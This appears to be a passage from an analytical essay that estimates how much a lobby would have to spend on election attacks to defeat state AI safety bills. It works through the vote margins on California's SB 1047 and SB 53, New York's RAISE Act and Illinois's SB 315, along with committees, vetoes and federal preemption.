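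The scheme also depends on how the lobby can pay. If it can pay only for a vote or only for a result, and can't single out decisive votes, it has to compensate a majority in full. Legislators can raise the price by agreeing to punish members who defect, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties make such agreements possible. A competing lobby can also make the scheme fail, and AI bills have well-funded groups on both sides.

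Election attacks are poorly suited to an offer of this kind. If a bill passes with 90 votes, no single vote is decisive, so a group that promised to attack only decisive votes would have nobody to attack. Its remaining option would be a small reward or penalty for every member, which has to outweigh what the member gains from her own vote (*b* in the earlier formula). If *b* is close to zero, a slight threat is enough to change her vote, however many others support the bill. If voters back home notice and approve of her vote, *b* is larger and the opponent has to spend a substantial amount.

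### Sponsors and committee chairs

Sharing the risk among many supporters works only if the opponent might attack any of them. An opponent that wants to make an example will usually pick a specific person. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, said of the super PAC opposing him, "They're targeting me to make an example of me," according to NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*.

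If the opponent is sure to attack the bill's sponsor, her added risk of losing her seat is *d*, whether the bill has 60 supporters or 110. With a *d* of 0.2, that risk is 20 percent, twice the most an ordinary supporter would accept in the earlier examples. At $5 million a race and 60 supporters, an ordinary supporter's added risk is about 1 percent. Sponsors usually care more about a bill than other members do and get more of the credit for it, so many will accept the higher risk. But if nobody does, the bill never reaches a vote, however large its majority would have been.

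Committee chairs are exposed for a different reason. A chair who can keep a bill from coming up for a vote can stop it alone, and there may be no recorded vote for anyone to criticize. Committees are also small, so losing a few supporters can kill a bill that the full House would have passed easily. Suppose a bill needs eight votes in a committee of 15 and has ten. If *f* is 0.3, its support drops to seven and it fails. It would need 12 supporters to survive.

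Dal Bó treats such extra hurdles as a protection, because a lobby pushing a bad bill has to get it past each one. But the hurdles also help a lobby that wants to stop a bill.

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models how interest groups influence politicians by threatening them. In the model, a politician who wants to be reelected adopts good policies in all circumstances if nobody threatens her, but only in some circumstances if interest groups can harass her, even if she is honest and able. The model implies that the public should make harassment more expensive and holding office more rewarding. Dal Bó and Di Tella also use it to explain why political parties exist.

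More rewarding offices may not help against an electoral threat. If the punishment is losing the seat, legislators fear it more when the seat is more valuable, so *L* rises.

Parties don't always provide the protection either. Di Tella told ProMarket that the idea came from watching regulators who took on powerful interests and were personally targeted with smear campaigns or long lawsuits. Their parties, he said, often left them to face the attacks alone. That seems a real danger for the sponsor of an AI bill, since colleagues who have lowered their own risk by joining a large majority have little reason to share hers.

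Party leaders can also protect some members at the expense of others. Rasmusen and Ramseyer quote Judy Topinka, then an Illinois state senator, who described in 1990 how the two parties arranged close votes. Each party supplied an agreed number of votes, so members from swing districts could be excused. On an AI bill, this would keep the easiest targets off the list of supporters, but it would leave the bill near 60 votes, with fewer members to share the risk. Whether that is wise depends on how much more vulnerable the excused members are. If dropping 20 of 80 supporters lowers the average *d* of the rest from 0.08 to 0.05, each remaining member is safer. If it lowers *d* only to 0.07, each is in more danger, and the bill has no votes to spare.

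Sponsors can share their own risk in a similar way. If a bill has 20 equal authors and the opponent can afford to attack four of them, each has a one-in-five chance of being attacked, provided the opponent can't tell who is leading. Allies can also promise to defend a sponsor. Defending one or two people costs far less than defending everyone who votes for the bill.

Threats may have their largest effect on people who never appear in a vote count. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) argues that the threat of punishment makes public office less attractive and discourages able people from seeking it. A potential sponsor who never runs, or who runs but writes bills about something else, isn't part of *S*, so *f* doesn't count her as a lost vote.

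## How do the votes on real AI bills compare with these thresholds?

The Illinois House passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0, so an opponent would have had to change 51 votes to stop it there. California's SB 1047 had a much narrower majority and would have failed in the state Assembly in 2024 if eight supporters had withheld their votes. But a hard-fought legislative race costs about twenty times as much in California as in Illinois. Breaking SB 1047's majority would therefore have cost more than breaking SB 315's, according to the formula for removing supporters seat by seat.

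According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most advanced models submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 became law.

### The roll calls

The last column of the table shows what share of a bill's supporters could have switched sides without defeating it. A dash marks a missing figure.

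| Bill | Chamber | Members | Votes needed | Votes for | Votes an opponent had to change | Share who could switch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 1047 | Assembly | 80 | 41 | 48 | 8 | 15% |
| SB 1047 | Senate (first vote) | 40 | 21 | 32 | 12 | 34% |
| SB 53 | Assembly | 80 | 41 | 59 | 19 | 31% |
| SB 53 | Senate | 40 | 21 | 29 | 9 | 28% |
| RAISE Act | Assembly | 150 | 76 | — | — | — |
| RAISE Act | Senate | 63 | 32 | 58 | 27 | 45% |
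| SB 315 | House | 118 | 60 | 110 | 51 | 45% |
| SB 315 | Senate | 59 | 30 | 52 | 23 | 42% |

The Illinois votes come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* and the New York vote from PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. For SB 1047, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 Assembly members who voted in favor, and LegiScan's *Votes* records the Senate's 32–1 vote in May 2024. The Senate voted again in August to accept the Assembly's changes. Support can shrink between those two Senate votes, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025 but only 29–8 in September.

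The California Assembly counts also grew after the votes. The Los Angeles Times first reported 41 votes for SB 1047, the minimum it needed to pass. For SB 53, an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) gave an early count of 45–7, but the final record shows 59–7. The counts probably grew because the Assembly lets members add their votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same.

SB 1047 may therefore have passed with no votes to spare, with seven members adding their votes after the outcome was settled. That would fit the coordination problem, in which a legislator feels safer backing a bill that already has a majority. But the seven may simply have been away from their desks, as members often are in the last days of a session, when the legislature votes on hundreds of bills. So an opponent might have needed to change as few as one vote or as many as eight.

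### What removing the supporters would cost

The table below shows what an opponent would have to spend to defeat each bill if it came back after an election. It uses the chamber where breaking the majority would cost less, except for the RAISE Act, where only the Senate's vote is available.

The first cost estimate favors the opponent by assuming that an attack raises a supporter's chance of losing by 0.2 (*d* = 0.2) and that every replacement votes the other way (*r* = 1). The second uses the central guess for an incumbent (*d* = 0.06) and an even chance that the replacement votes the other way (*r* = 0.5).

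| Bill | Chamber | Price of a race | Votes to change | Cost if assumptions favor the opponent | Cost with the central guess |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 1047 | Assembly | $4 million | 8 | $160 million | $1.1 billion |
| SB 53 | Senate | $4 million | 9 | $180 million | $1.2 billion |
| RAISE Act | Senate | $1 million | 27 | $135 million | $900 million |
| SB 315 | Senate | $380,000 | 23 | $44 million | $290 million |

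The California price is what one committee spent on a hard-fought open seat. The Illinois price is twice what Meta spent per House candidate, because a Senate district there has twice as many residents as a House district. The New York price is a guess. A state Senate district there has about 320,000 residents, more than an Illinois Senate district but fewer than a California Assembly district.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million nationwide in this election cycle, and Meta left $40 million in its state committees. Their combined $94 million would not have been enough to break the majority for either California bill or the RAISE Act, even with assumptions that favor the opponent. Leading the Future alone could have paid to break the majority for SB 315.

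The number of supporters also limits what an opponent can do in Illinois. If each attack has a one-in-five chance of changing a vote, changing 23 Senate votes takes about 115 attacks, but only 52 senators supported SB 315. A third of the Senate's seats weren't on the ballot in 2026. In the House, attacking all 110 supporters would cost only $21 million, but it would change 22 votes on average, and the opponent needs 51. So SB 315 passes the removal test in any single election. The RAISE Act also passes, at least in the New York Senate, where attacking all 58 supporters would change about 12 votes and the opponent needs 27.

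The vote on SB 1047 comes closest to the thresholds. Attacking all 48 of its Assembly supporters would cost $192 million and have about a 77 percent chance of changing eight votes, which would be worthwhile for an opponent with at least $250 million at stake. An opponent with $94 million to spend could attack 23 supporters, with about a 7 percent chance of success. If the bill had only 41 committed supporters, defeating one would be enough, and a $4 million attack would be worthwhile for anyone with more than $20 million at stake. Under the central guess of an attack's chance of success, that stake would have to exceed $133 million.

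SB 53 is safer than its nine-vote margin in the Senate suggests, because only half of California's senators face election at a time. An opponent could spend against about 15 of its 29 supporters in one year, and the chance of changing the nine votes needed to defeat it would be less than one in a thousand.

### Would a warning have worked?

The warning test measures whether a bill would survive if one colleague's defeat frightened some of its supporters into switching their votes. SB 315 in both chambers and the RAISE Act in the Senate would survive if 40 percent of supporters switched. SB 53 would fail in the Senate if 30 percent switched. SB 1047 would fail in the Assembly if 17 percent switched, and a single switch would have defeated it if its real support was 41 votes.

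This order reverses when we look at the risk to each legislator. If an opponent has $20 million, *d* is 0.2 and supporters accept a 10 percent risk of losing their seats, any majority large enough to pass a bill is safe at California prices. Under the same assumptions, SB 315's 110 House supporters in Illinois are safe only if a race costs more than about $360,000. That is nearly twice what Meta spent per candidate there, but about half the highest known total for a House race.

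New York's votes offer a weak test. Leading the Future came out against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, in November 2025. Two months later, the state Senate voted 58–1 for a bill amending the act, according to AI Law Wiki, the same margin as for the original. Bores and his Senate partner, Andrew Gounardes, also sponsored the Stop Deepfakes Act, which concerns labeling AI-generated content. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 60–1 and the Assembly 141–0.

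So announcing an attack on one sponsor didn't visibly deter his colleagues from supporting his other AI bills. But New York's session normally ends before late June, when Bores lost his congressional primary, so these votes probably came too early to show any effect of his defeat. The amending bill also weakened the RAISE Act, and the deepfakes bill may not have mattered much to Leading the Future.

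### Bills that some companies wanted

These large majorities are poor evidence of how many legislators would oppose a united industry, because parts of the industry supported the bills. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315 in the Illinois legislature. TechNet, an industry group, objected mainly to the bill's annual outside audits. Only five senators voted no, all Republicans.

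A company's support for a bill lowers *V*, the value of blocking it, because that company won't pay to stop the bill and the companies that oppose it have to cover a larger share of the cost. If TechNet's members objected only to the audits in SB 315, stopping the bill was worth no more to them than avoiding the audits, so a smaller majority would have been enough to deter them.

The order in which states act also matters. SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws, so a company that already publishes a safety framework for California can publish one for Illinois at little extra cost. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April 2026 that "aligned frameworks" in the three states could create a de facto national direction.

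The California votes show how much a bill's majority depends on its text. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* called SB 1047 wildly controversial among tech companies but said at least part of the industry accepted SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* described SB 53 as the weaker sequel. SB 53 won 11 more Assembly votes than SB 1047. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed another California bill, SB 813, so blocking it should also have been worth less to the industry. For a bill that most of the industry would fight, SB 1047's 48 votes are a better guide than the 110 for SB 315.

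However, a company's support for a bill doesn't protect the bill's sponsor from outside spending. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act, according to Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the network that spent over $8 million against Bores, the act's sponsor.

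### Committees and legislative leaders

A bill has to pass votes in smaller committees before the full chamber considers it. SB 1047 left the Senate's seven-member appropriations committee with five votes in favor and two members not voting. It needed four, so changing two votes would have stopped a bill that 32 senators later supported. SB 53 got six votes from the same committee a year later.

Both bills had first gone onto the committee's suspense file, where California's legislature holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides which may proceed. The committee often gives little public explanation for these decisions, which makes it hard for voters to blame anyone when a bill does not proceed.

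SB 53's last Assembly committee was larger, with 15 members. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows 12 in favor, one against and two not voting. To defeat the bill there, an opponent would have had to change five votes, compared with 19 on the floor.

In Illinois, SB 315 spent almost 13 months in the Senate's Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go, before senators revived it in May 2026 and rewrote it with four amendments. It then passed both chambers in three weeks. The House speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, was its first House sponsor, and the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on. More than 50 House members became co-sponsors on the day it passed, which may reflect the leaders' support more than each member's willingness to take a risk. Another bill with the same name, Illinois General Assembly's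 *SB3312*, went back to the Assignments Committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315, presumably because nobody needed it any more.

One chamber can also stop a bill that the other has passed. New York's Senate passed the New York AI Act, a separate bill on transparency and discrimination, in the same month as the RAISE Act. City & State New York (2025) reported that the AI Act died in the Assembly.

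The clearest recent case of an opponent bypassing the floor vote is Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill in Utah. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which never passed the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

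The opponent in that case sent a letter rather than spending $4 million. But few opponents have a president's influence over legislators of his own party, and Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

### The governor

Governor Newsom's veto defeated SB 1047 in September 2024 without any legislator changing their vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber in California and New York and three-fifths in Illinois. The table shows how many yes votes an opponent would have to change to prevent an override if the governor vetoed the bill.

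| Bill | Chamber | Votes for | Votes needed to override | Votes an opponent would have to change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 1047 | Assembly | 48 | 54 | 0 |
| SB 53 | Assembly | 59 | 54 | 6 |
| SB 53 | Senate | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| RAISE Act | Senate | 58 | 42 | 17 |
| SB 315 | House | 110 | 71 | 40 |
| SB 315 | Senate | 52 | 36 | 17 |

SB 1047 fell six votes short of a veto-proof majority in the Assembly. The legislature never tried to override the veto, and FastDemocracy still lists the bill's last action as consideration of the veto pending.

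SB 53, the RAISE Act in the New York Senate and SB 315 all had enough votes to override a veto, but members who voted for a bill might not vote to override. Each state's governor belongs to the party that controls the legislature, so an override would mean a public fight with their own governor, who can retaliate against members' other bills and projects. The legislature may also have adjourned by the time the veto arrives. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. In New York, Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) judged an override unlikely because Democrats had lost their supermajority in the Senate. The RAISE Act received 58 votes there, but some came from Republicans, who might not have joined a Democratic fight with a Democratic governor.

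Governors therefore have a lot of influence over what a bill contains. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced AI models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 put many of the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to encourage innovation as well as protect the public.

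New York's governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments," changes that the legislature agrees to pass after she signs a bill. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 but didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9, which gave her time to negotiate. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the state constitution sets no deadline for lawmakers to send a bill to the governor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments she obtained were significant.

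The original act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments reduced the penalties, covered fewer developers and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Intense lobbying in June failed to stop the legislature from passing the act, but six months later the companies got a more favorable text without anyone losing a seat. The lobbying may have influenced Hochul, or she may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's. Both the original act and the weaker version got 58 votes in the Senate, so the size of the majority did not preserve the original text.

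Lobbying a governor doesn't always work. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Attacking a law after it passes

Because a repeal has to get through both chambers and past the governor, it costs far more than blocking a bill in one chamber.

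Blocking SB 53 would have taken nine changed votes in the Senate. Repealing it would take ten in the Senate and 20 in the Assembly, even if every member who did not vote for SB 53 supported the repeal. At $20 million per changed vote, blocking the bill would have cost $180 million. Repealing it would cost $600 million, and the opponent would still have to persuade the governor. In Illinois, with the same assumptions in the opponent's favor, the cost rises from $44 million for blocking to about $93 million for repeal.

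Repealing SB 315 in Illinois would also achieve less than blocking the first such law would have, because the companies would still have to follow similar rules in California and New York.

Legislators can still weaken a law without repealing it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mostly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but legislators may also have had their own doubts about the law. No published account attributes the change to legislators losing their seats.

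### Congress can override them all

A federal law can override state laws that conflict with it, which is called preemption. If Congress preempted state AI safety laws, an Illinois law would lose its force whether 60 or 110 members of the state House had supported it. That helps explain why Leading the Future works mainly in federal races.

Several attempts to block state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were trying again by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order can put pressure on states but can't repeal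 their laws.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the preemption. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

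On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing that clause with "floor preemption," which would let a state law stand if it protected the public more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the nation's governors had also asked Congress to preserve state authority over how people and businesses use AI and to leave national and international risks to Washington.

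As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they can block a preemption bill. They will need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. A federal floor would need some Republican support, and Republicans could ask for a stronger limit on state laws in return.
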